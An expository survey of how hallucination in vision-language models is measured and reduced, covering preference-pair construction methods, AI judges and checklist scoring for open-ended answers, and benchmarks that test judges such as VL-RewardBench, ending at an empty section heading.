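When an AI model labels preference pairs, the labels reproduce its mistakes about the image. The risk is greatest when a model labels its own replies, as OmniLMM does in one version of RLAIF-V, but stronger models misread images too. While building RefoMB, a benchmark in the same paper, the researchers found that GPT-4V often got the presence and number of objects wrong.

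Counting gives every claim equal weight, so a wrong shade of blue counts as much as an invented person. It also favours short replies, which have fewer claims to get wrong. Yu and colleagues counter this by dropping pairs in which the chosen reply is too short, until the chosen and rejected replies differ in length by less than one word on average. This balances the dataset as a whole, but a pair with a much shorter chosen reply can remain if other pairs offset it.

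### Adding errors to a correct reply

The labeller's mistakes matter less if the errors in the rejected answers are deliberate. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) use this idea in POVID, the method they present in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*. They took 17,000 prompts and their answers from the data used to train LLaVA, kept each original answer as the chosen reply, and had GPT-4V write a corrupted copy as the rejected one.

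For image descriptions, GPT-4V added objects that often appear in such scenes, changed how objects relate to each other, or altered attributes such as colour. One original description has two men in a small boat, one rowing and the other watching a television. In the corrupted copy, the men have fishing poles and are both watching the television. Fishing poles are common in boats, so a reader who sees only the text has no reason to doubt them. For questions that need reasoning, GPT-4V corrupted the reasoning and, where necessary, the answer.

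Zhou and colleagues also provoked errors from the model they were training. They added visual noise to the image, had the model predict each word of the correct answer from the words before it, and used the resulting text as a second rejected reply. The noise made the model rely more on which words usually go together. After "There are a knife and", it ranked "fork" above "plate", although the image showed a plate. With too much noise, it ranked "pixel" highest.

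Training on the corrupted copies reduced LLaVA 1.5's response-level CHAIR rate from 66.8% to 39.6%. Training on the noisy images alone reduced it to 50.4%, and training on both reduced it to 31.8%. The further reduction from adding the noisy images suggests that the errors GPT-4V introduced did not cover all the errors LLaVA makes.

POVID also assumes that the original answers are right. Li and colleagues explain in the VLFeedback paper that text-only models wrote this kind of data from descriptions of the images, without seeing them. A mistake in the original would usually remain in the corrupted copy, so the preference label would still be correct. But the chosen reply would contain a hallucination, which would make it unreliable as an answer key.

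### Removing errors and matching the style

In *Beyond Hallucinations*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) started from real model errors. Their method, HA-DPO, uses photographs from Visual Genome, where people have described an average of 21 objects per image, along with their attributes and relations. A vision-language model describes a photograph, and GPT-4 checks the description against the human notes and corrects any errors. The original description becomes the rejected reply, and the corrected version becomes the chosen one.

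When GPT-4 corrects another model's reply to make a preference pair, the two versions differ in style as well as accuracy. Zhao and colleagues found that a model trained on such pairs lost fluency until it repeated the same word or sentence. They therefore had GPT-4 rewrite both versions, keeping the errors in only one. With both replies in GPT-4's style, training no longer damaged fluency. Three rounds of rewriting for 2,000 images produced 6,000 replies of each kind, and question-and-answer versions brought the total to about 16,000 pairs.

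GPT-4 can't see the photograph, so it may treat anything missing from the notes as a hallucination. Zhao and colleagues tested how well GPT-4 judged single sentences using the same kind of notes. About 11% of the sentences it called hallucinated were correct, and it missed about 11% of the real hallucinations. When people added more facts about each image, these figures fell to 2% and 8%. The training pairs were made without these additional facts, so some chosen replies have probably lost correct details and others still contain errors.

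Training raised MiniGPT-4's accuracy on the random version of POPE from 51% to 86%, largely because the model no longer answered yes to nearly every question. But the share of sentences in its detailed descriptions that contained a hallucination fell only from 47.3% to 44.4%.

### Whether artificial errors resemble real ones

Different models make different mistakes, which is a problem for any dataset whose errors are taken from another model or invented. The supplement to *RLAIF-V* compares models' hallucination scores across the categories of MMHal-Bench. The scores of LLaVA 1.0 and LLaVA 1.5, two generations of the same model, were negatively correlated. A correlation across these categories is unreliable because the benchmark has only 96 questions, but the result does not support the idea that one model's errors can substitute for another's.

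Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OViP*, argue that edited replies "fail to reflect actual model errors". They instead have the model write 16 replies to a prompt during training. A language model scores each reply against a reference answer, and only replies with clearly different scores form a pair. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) similarly describes sampling several replies from the model and selecting the pair with a trained classifier that estimates each reply's probability of containing a hallucination.

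*Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (Nam and Jeong, 2026) compares versions of LLaVA 1.5 trained on different kinds of preference pairs. In the paper's method, ViPSy, the model describes an image several times, and an image generator draws a picture from each description. A judge lists the objects that recur in these pictures and in the original. The model then writes eight new replies with this list as a hint, and the judge picks the best and worst grounded to form a pair. In one pair, the chosen reply correctly places a bicycle on the left, while the rejected one places it on the right and adds a second bicycle.

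| Training pairs | Source of the errors | Replies with a false object (Object HalBench) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.3% |
| HA-DPO | Models' own, rewritten by GPT-4 | 39.0% |
| POVID | GPT-4V's additions and noisy images | 31.6% |
| RLAIF-V | The model's own replies | 8.6% |
| ViPSy | The model's own replies | 4.0% |

The methods also differ in their judges, prompts and number of pairs, so the table does not isolate the source of the errors. TPR, a method that edits replies, reached 11.0%, close to RLAIF-V's result.

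A better-controlled experiment in the same paper changed only which model wrote the replies. Nam and Jeong averaged five hallucination scores, and LLaVA 1.5 averaged 25.2 before training. Training on pairs of its own replies reduced the average to 3.7, compared with 11.2 for replies from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a much larger model, and 15.6 for replies from GPT-5 mini. Correcting the model's own mistakes thus worked better than showing it the mistakes of stronger models. The experiment did not include planted errors, so it is only indirect evidence against them.

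Fine-tuning on a stronger model's descriptions can even make a model worse. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA 1.5 on up to 10,000 descriptions by Qwen3-VL-8B, without any preference pairs. Its F1 on POPE fell below the original 85.9, and fell further as they added descriptions. They think that the descriptions included details LLaVA could not detect, such as a small object in a corner, and that this trained LLaVA to guess.

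In one comparison by Liu and colleagues, renewing the preference pairs during training did not reduce hallucination. LLaVA 1.5 hallucinated in 27.1% of its replies on Object HalBench with renewed pairs and in 26.6% with a fixed set. Using a model's own replies may therefore matter more than constantly updating them.

Planted errors are useful for testing a judge because the tester knows exactly where they are. But a judge could become good at spotting the kind of detail GPT-4V adds on request and still miss the mistakes models make unprompted. This risk applies to VL-RewardBench, which tests judges and includes pairs from several of these datasets, and to reward models trained on deliberately altered replies.

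### Checking and repairing finished pairs

Every method produces some bad pairs, and one remedy is to have other models review the pairs. In *Beyond Seeing*, Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026) had models review 8,386 pairs released by an earlier project, HSA-DPO. In each pair, the rejected reply contains hallucinations and the chosen reply is a rewrite meant to remove them.

Two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o mini, received the image and both replies. They were instructed to approve a pair only if the rewrite was clearly better grounded in the image, kept the essential correct content and added no important hallucination. For pairs that failed, LLaVA 1.5 used the judges' reasons to try to repair the chosen reply, and GPT-4.1 mini decided whether to accept the repair.

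Alqahtani and colleagues ran the procedure twice, the second time with two solved examples in the prompt. One example shows an approved rewrite that removes an unsupported mention of a dog. The other shows a rejected rewrite that replaces an unsupported mention of a bicycle with an equally unsupported mention of a motorcycle.

| | No examples | Two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs checked | 8,386 | 8,386 |
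| Rejected | 568 (6.8%) | 1,254 (15.0%) |
| Repaired | 473 | 1,063 |
| Repairs approved | 244 | 746 |
| Pairs kept | 8,062 | 7,878 |

Two short examples raised the rejection rate for the same pairs from 6.8% to 15.0%, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of how many are bad. The examples also raised the approval rate for repairs from 52% to 70%.

Both rates would probably be higher under a stricter procedure, because a pair was kept if either judge approved it. If each judge recognised 70% of bad pairs and their mistakes were independent, both would reject only 49% of the bad pairs, and the other 51% would be kept. Requiring approval from both judges would keep only 9% of the bad pairs, but would also lose more good ones.

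The prompt may have made the judges even more lenient, because it identified which reply was the rewrite and listed the hallucinations that the original was supposed to contain. If the replies had been unlabelled and in random order, the judges would have had to work out for themselves which was better.

The checks had no clear effect on training. On Object HalBench, LLaVA 1.5 included a false object in 53.0% of its descriptions before training and in 37.7% after standard training on all the unchecked pairs. With the checked pairs, the rate was 36.0% for the version without examples and 40.3% for the version with examples, which rejected and repaired the most pairs. If the test had 300 descriptions, the first version produced five fewer descriptions with a false object than the unchecked pairs did, and the second produced eight more.

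Alqahtani and colleagues trained each version only once. They also used a modified loss for the checked pairs, which requires a wider gap between the two replies when the rejected reply has severe errors, so even a large difference between versions could not have been attributed to the checks alone. No person reviewed a sample of the judges' decisions, so it is unknown how many of the pairs the judges rejected were really faulty and how many faulty pairs they approved.

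## Scoring open-ended answers with an AI judge

Most tests with open-ended questions now use an AI judge to decide whether the replies are correct. The judge's accuracy depends largely on the information it receives about the image. Some judges receive the image itself, while others receive only text about it.

### Rating one reply at a time

The 96 questions of MMHal-Bench, from *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, combine eight types of question with 12 topics, such as animals, food and vehicles. The paper gives an example of each type, with an incorrect reply from LLaVA:

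| Type | Question | Correct answer | LLaVA's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | What colour is the fire hydrant's cap? | Yellow | Red |
| Absent object | Is the jam on the bread strawberry? | There is no jam | Yes |
| Comparison | Which electronic device is larger? | The iPod touch on the left | The iPod is larger than the cell phone |
| Counting | How many oysters are there? | Five | Three |
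| Spatial relation | Where is the yellow boat relative to the white yacht? | In front | Behind |
| Environment | Indoors or outdoors? | Indoors, in an ice stadium | Outdoors, on a frozen lake |
| Description | Describe the image in detail | A book, a pen and a television showing a man | A man sitting in front of a television |
| Other | What is the name of the book? | *Proverbial Philosophy* | *The Over-Soul* |

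Sun and colleagues wrote new questions about images from the validation and test sets of OpenImages, a public collection of labelled photographs, so that models were unlikely to have trained on them. They chose questions that a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA had got wrong, but the judge found hallucinations in only 84% of this model's replies in the final evaluation. The model may have answered some questions differently the second time, or the judge may have missed some errors.

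The judge is GPT-4, whose public interface accepted only text at the time. It never sees the image. For each reply it receives the names of some things in the image (taken from the OpenImages labels), the question, an answer written by a person, and the reply itself. The prompt also contains five solved examples. GPT-4 writes a short explanation and then chooses a rating:

| Rating | Informativeness | Hallucination |
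|---|---|---|
| 6 | Very informative, with good analysis or reasoning | No |
| 5 | Very informative | No |
| 4 | Somewhat informative | No |
| 3 | Not informative | No |
| 2 | Very informative | Yes |
| 1 | Somewhat informative | Yes |
| 0 | Not informative | Yes |

A test run produces two numbers, the mean rating and the hallucination rate. Replies rated below 3 count as hallucinated, as Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) state in *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*. Suppose a model's replies to six questions are rated 6, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The ratings add up to 16, so the mean is 2.67. Three of the six are below 3, so the hallucination rate is 50%.

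Any reply without a hallucination scores higher than any reply with one. Fixing the only error in a very informative reply raises its rating from 2 to at least 5, while making an uninformative, error-free reply somewhat informative adds only one point. The number of errors does not affect the rating, so a long description with one wrong colour gets the same 2 as one with five invented people if the judge finds both very informative.

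The mean rating can also improve while the hallucination rate gets worse. Before Sun and colleagues trained their 13-billion-parameter model on human preferences, it had a mean rating of 2.43 and a hallucination rate of 55%. Afterwards, the mean was 2.53 and the rate was 57%.

### Comparing two replies

In *RLAIF-V*, Yu and colleagues argue that the judge in tests like MMHal-Bench gets too little information about the images. Their test, RefoMB, has 120 images, taken from seven existing benchmarks, with three instructions for each image. About two-thirds of the 360 instructions test perception and the rest test reasoning. Some ask for creative work, such as a story or an advertisement based on the image.

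The judge is again GPT-4 without the image, but it reads a description that averages 706 words. The descriptions took several steps to produce:

1. GPT-4V described each image in response to six prompts about different aspects of it.
2. GPT-4 merged these texts into a draft.
3. Annotators added missing details and corrected errors, in at least three rounds.
4. At least two graduate students checked each description.

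GPT-4 then compares the model's reply with GPT-4V's reply to the same instruction. It gives one verdict on trustworthiness, which depends on the number of hallucinations, and another on how well the reply helps the user overall. Each verdict is a win, a loss or a tie. One published win rate is 22.7% for 11 instructions, or two and a half wins, which suggests that a tie counts as half a win. Four comparisons might turn out like this:

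| Instruction | Trustworthiness | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Win | Win |
| 2 | Win | Loss |
| 3 | Tie | Loss |
| 4 | Loss | Loss |
| Win rate | 62.5% | 25% |

GPT-4V would score 50% against itself, so this model makes fewer errors than GPT-4V but is less useful. MMHal-Bench would have combined both qualities in a single rating.

A win rate doesn't measure how many replies contain a hallucination, because a reply with three errors beats one with four. GPT-4V may also have had an advantage, since it wrote both the competing replies and the first drafts of the descriptions. If it misread an image the same way both times and the annotators missed the mistake, the judge would treat the error as correct.

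### The dispute over the MMHal-Bench judge

Sun and colleagues tested their judge on replies from two models, the LLaVA version already mentioned and IDEFICS-80B. GPT-4 agreed with people in 94% of cases about whether a reply contained a hallucination. It judged that 84% of LLaVA's replies and 61% of IDEFICS-80B's did. If people's rates were similar, a judge that always answered "yes" would have agreed with them about 72% of the time, much less often than GPT-4 did. But both models were weak by later standards, and many of their errors were probably obvious, such as calling a yellow cap red.

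In *RLHF-V*, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4 could not reliably detect hallucinations on MMHal-Bench because the text about the images was incomplete. They used GPT-4's scores for informativeness but had people judge hallucination. They did not report a figure for GPT-4's agreement with human judges.

One of the solved examples in the MMHal-Bench prompt illustrates the problem. The object names are "Fashion accessory, Mammal, Dog, Umbrella", and the human answer describes a dog under a yellow umbrella on a beach. The reply to be judged adds that the dog is brown and near the water. According to the model solution, the reply is false because there is no water in the image. But neither the object names nor the human answer mentions water or the dog's colour, so GPT-4 would have to guess whether each detail was right, while someone who had seen the photograph could tell that the water was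 wrong and the colour acceptable.

Missing information can lead the judge to reject a true detail because the human answer omits it, or to accept an invented one because it sounds plausible. The prompt includes a warning that the human answer may be incomplete and an instruction to be cautious, which probably leads to fewer false alarms but more missed errors.

GPT-4 gave both sizes of InstructBLIP a hallucination rate of 58%, while the people in *RLHF-V* found hallucinations in 64.4% of InstructBLIP's replies, a difference of about six questions. These rates are fairly close, but a judge can get the total nearly right while misjudging many individual replies, as long as its false alarms and missed errors roughly balance.

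*RLAIF-V* later measured how often a human annotator agreed with the AI judge's verdicts on MMHal-Bench and RefoMB. It sampled 100 pairs of replies from each test, drawn from six models including GPT-4V and LLaVA 1.5. For MMHal-Bench, the reply with the higher rating won, and equal ratings meant a tie. The annotator agreed with 85 of the 100 verdicts for MMHal-Bench and 96 of the 100 for RefoMB.

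The 94% and the 85% measure different things:

| | 94% | 85% |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge decides | Whether one reply contains a hallucination | Which of two replies has the higher rating |
| Does informativeness matter? | No | Yes |
| Are ties possible? | No | Yes |
| Models tested | Two | Six, including stronger ones |

A comparison based on two ratings can be wrong if either rating is wrong. If GPT-4 rated each reply correctly 94% of the time and its mistakes were independent, both ratings would be correct in 88% of pairs. Some wrong ratings leave the order unchanged, so the real relationship is less simple, but the two figures needn't conflict.

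Ties are another likely source of disagreement. MMHal-Bench has only seven possible ratings, and 34 of its 100 verdicts were ties, compared with nine for RefoMB. Two replies can both deserve a 5 even though a person reading them side by side would prefer one.

The comparison between 85 and 96 is more direct because the same team used the same procedure for both. With 100 pairs each, the 11-point difference has a margin of error of about 8 points, so RefoMB's advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The experiment also doesn't show that the longer descriptions caused the advantage, because the judge in RefoMB compares two replies directly, whereas the MMHal-Bench verdicts came from separate ratings. To isolate the effect of the descriptions, researchers would have to add them to MMHal-Bench and leave everything else unchanged.

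Both percentages may also be too high, because the annotator saw the judge's verdict before forming an independent one. People often accept a reasonable verdict that they would not have reached on their own.

Researchers still use MMHal-Bench, sometimes with a newer judge. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) keeps the original scale but replaces GPT-4 with GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues keep GPT-4, and one of their results is a reason not to rely on a single test. After ordinary direct preference optimization, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, included a false object in 30.6% of its descriptions on Object HalBench, down from 43.2%, but its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench rose from 49% to 52%, or about three more answers with hallucinations.

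### Replacing the overall rating with a checklist

Many recent tests give the judge a checklist, written in advance, of what a good answer to each question must contain. The judge checks each item separately. In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) argue that judges are more consistent when making narrow checks than when weighing a whole reply.

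A checklist also needs a rule for combining its results. *PerceptionRubrics* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models describe images in detail. Each image's checklist has an average of four essential facts and six details that models often invent, omit or misread. A description that fails on any essential fact scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the share of the error-prone details that it gets right.

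Suppose an image has four essential facts and six error-prone details. A description that gets all four facts and three of the details right scores 50%. Another that gets three facts and all six details right scores zero, although it passes nine of the ten checks. Wei and colleagues defend this strictness by pointing out that one wrong digit can make a financial table useless. Under this rule, a model can be right about most things and still score low. If it gets each essential fact right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all four right only 66% of the time.

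Chen and colleagues distinguish between leaving something out and getting it wrong. Their test, GAMUT, consists of 1,813 questions about what a person might be looking at, mostly photographed with smart glasses. One question asks what a dish is, what its key ingredients are and how to prepare it. The judge decides whether the reply meets, partly meets, omits or contradicts each item. With M, P, S and C as the numbers of items in these four groups, the score is:

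score = (M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C)

A reply that meets three of four items and omits the fourth scores 3/4, or 75%. If it contradicts the fourth item instead, it scores (3 − 2)/(3 + 2), or 20%. GAMUT calculates this score separately for critical, valuable and background items, and gives them weights of 60%, 30% and 10%. For questions with many good answers, an item can require the reply to name, for example, at least two dishes from a list of seven.

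*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses an AI judge to give each reply two verdicts, one on coverage and one on contradictions. People wrote a list of essential and non-essential facts for each of about 1,500 questions. A reply counts as accurate only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing. When the researchers tested the judge, they set the threshold for coverage at half of the essential facts.

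The differences are clearest for a reply that gets three of four essential items right:

| Test | Fourth item missing | Fourth item wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PerceptionRubrics | 0% | 0% |
| GAMUT | 75% | 20% |
| FACTS Multimodal | Accurate | Not accurate |

The last two tests therefore treat a hallucination as worse than an omission. PerceptionRubrics gives both replies a zero, so its score can't show whether a model invents things or leaves them out. *MM-THEBench* (2026) applies checklists to a model's reasoning steps and has the judge record whether hallucination caused each failure.

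The length of the checklist also matters in all-or-nothing scoring. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a test of what people can infer from an image or video at a glance, requires a reply to meet every item, but 71.5% of its questions have only one. People wrote the questions, answers and checklists. Three rounds of review then reduced 3,466 proposed questions to 522, mainly by removing those that were ambiguous or that someone could answer just by looking closely.

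### Whether the judge should see the image

The argument for withholding the image is that judges misread images too. *RLAIF-V* chose text-only GPT-4 over GPT-4V for this reason. Models have improved since then, but the argument still applies to hard questions. The judge in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* is Claude Opus 5, which itself answered only 32.5% of the image questions correctly. It can still grade replies because it is given the correct answer and only needs to decide whether a reply matches it. By default it does not see the image, so it cannot substitute its own reading of the image for the human-written answer.

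Guo and colleagues had two other models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, grade the same replies from five models. Each pair of judges agreed on over 95% of the replies. Claude Opus 5 scored its own replies 0.44 points lower than the comparison would predict, so it showed no sign of favouring itself. These results suggest that the choice of judge matters little when the checklist is precise. They don't show that the checklist is right, because all three judges relied on it and would have repeated any mistake in it.

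The choice of judge made a larger difference in PerceptionRubrics. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that reads only text, gave scores about 6 points lower than GPT-5.5. Both judges ranked the three tested models in the same order. A ranking may therefore stay the same under a different judge even when the scores are not comparable.

Text-only judging works best when the answer is short. *LIVE* (November 2026), a test of hallucination across several images, includes 2,909 open-ended questions, such as what type of road is visible in two of the images. Another text-only model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compares each reply with a brief reference answer. The judge only has to recognise different wordings of the same answer.

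Long descriptions are harder to score because they can include things the reference text doesn't mention. The references for PerceptionRubrics average 770 words, but the judge checks only about ten items per image. If a description gets every item right but adds a bird that isn't there, it can still get full marks. A longer checklist would help, but nobody can list everything a model might invent.

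The FACTS judge checks replies for contradictions with the image and common knowledge as well as with the written facts. One question asks for a description of a mural showing the first nine letters of the alphabet. The reply covers all four essential facts but says the artist's signature is in white letters in the corner of the mural, when it is in black letters underneath. The judge caught the error because someone had listed the signature as a non-essential fact. If nobody had listed it, only a judge that could see the image could have noticed the error.

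Some judges work from the image without reference text. The judge in *AnE* (2026) receives the images, the question and the answer, and rates hallucination from 0 (none) to 5 (dominant). It also names the type of error, such as a visual error or a fabricated entity. This method avoids the work of writing reference answers, but it can't detect a mistake about an image that the judge and the model both make.

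Cheng and colleagues compared their judge with people who had checked replies sentence by sentence. The judge found 78.3% of the contradictions that people had marked. People had also marked 63.4% of the contradictions it reported, so more than a third of its reports were false alarms by their standard. People found contradictions in about 28% of cases and the judge in about 35%, as calculated from these and the other published figures, so the judge made the models look somewhat less accurate than they were.

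This shows that a judge can be unreliable even when it has access to the image. It doesn't show whether seeing the image helps, since the researchers did not report results for the same judge without it. For short factual answers, a checked reference is probably enough, and showing the judge the image mainly gives it another way to make mistakes. For long descriptions, a judge needs the image to catch invented details that the reference doesn't cover, and people should check a sample of the errors it reports.

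The reference text needs as much scrutiny as the judge. In PerceptionRubrics, models including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Seed 1.8 wrote and revised the reference descriptions. The researchers discarded images on which the models could not agree, and people checked the rest. This removes many errors, but a mistake that all the models made could get past a light check. The references may also favour models related to those that wrote them. Gemini and Seed models took the top four places, but they may simply be the best at describing images, and GPT-5.5, which is related to GPT-5.2, came well below them.

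### Results for current models

The most recent results for leading models come from *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, published in October 2026. Guo and colleagues tested 25 models, usually at their highest reasoning setting. The table shows the percentage of questions that people and some of the models answered correctly:

| | Images | Images and video |
|---|---|---|
| People | 94.1% | 93.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.6% | 53.6% |
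| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.3% | 44.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.2% | 41.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 44.8% | 37.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44.7% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 38.3% | 33.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 25.5% |

GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 on images is small enough to be uncertain, because the combined score already has a margin of error of about 4 points and there are only 288 image questions. GPT-6 Astra answered just 2.4% of these questions correctly without the images, so guessing from the text doesn't explain its score.

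A model can answer these questions wrongly without hallucinating. On one question, about whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars, a model can describe both cars correctly but misjudge the gap. Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 failed replies by cause. The most common causes were missing a decisive visual clue (21%) and misidentifying an object, a person or someone's role (20%). Misidentification often produces a false statement about the image, while a missed clue may only lead to a bad inference.

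Models scored higher when they could inspect the image with software tools. On a subset of 388 questions, some about videos, Claude Opus 5 rose from 30.8% to 51.3% when it worked through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The best combination, GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's Codex, reached 59.3%. Results without tools may understate what people can get from these models in practice.

Models do better when they only have to describe what is visible. In the PerceptionRubrics results from June 2026, Seed 2.0 Lite scored highest at 70.1%, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash at 69.9%. The best open model, Qwen3.5, scored 61.6%, GPT-5.4 scored 60.8%, and GPT-5.5 scored 55.2%. GPT-4o, from May 2024, scored 12.6%. Wei and colleagues found that software screenshots were the hardest type of image for most models.

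GAMUT, from August 2026, depends more on general knowledge, because a model has to recognise an object and then explain a good deal about it. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 14 models tested, at 58.7%. Chen and colleagues also tried a version that names the object in the question. Scores rose by a similar amount for all models, which suggests that the ranking was due more to differences in knowledge than to differences in visual recognition.

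None of these three scores is a hallucination rate. The contradiction verdicts in FACTS come closer, although they include errors about the world, such as the year in which a locomotive entered service. The results date from December 2025, so newer models have since replaced the ones tested:

| Model | Essential facts covered | No contradiction | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7% | 58.8% | 46.9% |
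| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.4% | 57.3% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5 | 59.9% | 64.7% | 44.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 51.1% | 39.2% |
| Grok 4 | 57.8% | 32.0% | 25.7% |

The Gemini models covered more of the essential facts than GPT-5, but their replies contained contradictions more often. Someone who cares only about avoiding false statements would choose GPT-5, although it is third in accuracy. The judge marked 35.3% of GPT-5's replies as containing a contradiction. If the judge's error rates from the comparison with people also apply to these replies, the true figure is closer to 29%.

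## Testing whether a judge can pick the better answer

Researchers test a judge by having it pick the better answer in preference pairs with checked labels. Guessing gives a pairwise accuracy of 50%. The main difficulty is finding pairs that are hard but correctly labelled, since a judge that disagrees with a label may be right.

### How VL-RewardBench selects its pairs

*VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,250 pairs, of which 749 are on hallucination, 318 on reasoning and 183 on general questions. The hallucination pairs come from POVID, RLAIF-V and RLHF-V, and the general ones from VLFeedback and WildVision.

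Most pairs in these datasets are easy for a good judge, so Li and colleagues looked for ones that small models get wrong. Four models of about 7 billion parameters (LLaVA 1.5, LLaVA 1.6, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL) each judged every pair three times, with the replies in random order, and each model's majority vote counted as its verdict. They kept a pair only if all four verdicts contradicted the label, which left 3,785 pairs. They argue that a pair several models get wrong is probably hard in itself, whereas a single model's error may only reflect a quirk of that model.

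Three of the researchers then went through the 3,785 pairs, and two others checked their work. They discarded pairs in which the chosen reply was actually worse or both replies were wrong. They also dropped pairs that differed only in style, had unclear images or required expertise beyond graduate level. They kept 932 pairs and tagged most of them by type of error.

The 318 reasoning pairs instead come from answers that GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave to questions from two existing tests, MMMU-Pro (college exam questions) and MathVerse (mathematics with diagrams). The researchers paired answers that differed in length by less than 10%, used GPT-4o to propose the better one in each pair, and had people check the proposals. They did not use small models to filter these pairs.

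### Wrong labels in the source datasets

People discarded 2,853 of the 3,785 pairs, or 75%. Searching for pairs on which four models contradict the label finds mislabelled pairs as well as hard ones, so this doesn't mean that three quarters of the labels in the source datasets are wrong.

Suppose that 5% of the labels in a pool of 100,000 pairs are wrong, and that all four models contradict 40% of the wrong labels but only 1% of the right ones. The search would select 2,000 mislabelled pairs and 950 correctly labelled ones, so about 68% of the selected pairs would have a wrong label, compared with 5% of the pool.

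The real pool was probably about this size. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists 83,000 pairs for RLAIF-V alone, and POVID adds about 17,000. The discarded pairs would be less than 3% of such a pool, and some of them were merely ambiguous. But the search must have missed other wrong labels, because it dropped a pair as soon as one small model agreed with its label. The selection therefore shows that the source datasets contain wrong labels, but not how many.

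Some of the 932 remaining labels are also debatable. On a sample of 100 pairs, Cohen's kappa between annotators ranged from 0.56 to 0.90 and averaged 0.70.

### What the 2024 scores mean

Li and colleagues tested 16 models. Each judged every pair five times in random order, and the majority decided. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall | Macro average |
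|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.8 | 72.5 | 64.2 | 67.2 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 65.8 | 62.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.4 | 55.0 | 62.3 | 55.3 | 53.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.7 | 34.5 | 58.2 | 41.5 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 38.1 | 32.8 | 58.0 | 39.5 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 31.6 | 19.1 | 51.1 | 28.3 | 33.9 |

The macro average gives the three groups equal weight. For GPT-4o it is:

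(49.1 + 67.6 + 70.5) / 3 = 62.4

The overall score gives every pair equal weight, so hallucination makes up 60% of it. Neither the overall score nor the macro average reliably measures how well a judge detects hallucinations. The reward model IXC-2.5-Reward has the same overall score as GPT-4o (65.8%) and a much higher macro average (70.0%), but it scores five points lower on hallucination.

Qwen2-VL-7B scored 19.1% on hallucination, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because it was one of the four models used to select the pairs and had already judged every one of them wrongly. It would have scored zero if it had repeated all its verdicts, so the 19.1% mainly measures how often its verdict changed on a second attempt.

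The hallucination pairs were selected without GPT-4o mini, yet it scored only 34.5% on them. With 749 pairs, the margin of error is about 3.4 points, so chance doesn't explain a score this far below 50%. GPT-4o mini probably shares some of the small models' biases. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) cites a finding that judges tend to favour the more informative of two answers even when it contradicts the image. A judge with that bias would do well on many ordinary pairs but would score below 50% on a test made up of cases where the more informative answer is wrong.

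Reversing every verdict of Qwen2-VL-7B would give it a hallucination score of 80.9%, higher than any other judge in the table, but would make it useless on ordinary pairs. When Li and colleagues drew pairs at random with the same mix of tasks, the Gemini models scored over 95%. VL-RewardBench can thus separate judges that look equally good on easy pairs, but its scores greatly overstate how often those judges would err when labelling a typical dataset.

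### Errors by type and repeated votes

Li and colleagues also compared judges' error rates across types of pair. GPT-4o mini chose the wrong reply in 67.9% of pairs about whether an object is present. Qwen2-VL-7B was wrong in 80.9% of pairs about recognising things such as text or a scene. The average error rate on reasoning pairs was 41.8%. The researchers conclude that perception is harder for judges than reasoning.

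The comparison is unfair, since only the perception pairs were chosen because small models failed on them. The best judges don't show the same pattern. Gemini 1.5 Pro did better on hallucination than on reasoning, and GPT-4o did only three points worse on hallucination, even though it had written some of the reasoning replies and proposed the labels.

Larger models made fewer mistakes. Qwen2-VL's error rate on counting fell from 74.1% for the 7-billion-parameter version to 55.9% for the 72-billion one, while errors on reasoning fell with size by only 6 points on average. Part of the improvement in counting may again come from how the pairs were selected, since the test includes only pairs that the smaller version got wrong.

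Asking a judge several times and taking the majority verdict helped some models and harmed others. GPT-4o's macro average rose from 60.3% with one vote to 62.7% with seven. GPT-4o mini's average barely changed. Five votes lowered Qwen2-VL-72B's average by 1.7 points and Molmo-72B's by 2.6.

Majority voting may have made two of the models worse because it makes a judge more consistent, even on pairs that it usually gets wrong. If a judge has a 60% chance of being right on a pair and its votes are independent, the majority of five is right 68% of the time. With a 40% chance, the majority is right only 32% of the time. Both of the models that got worse had macro averages below 50%.

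### Multimodal RewardBench and later tests

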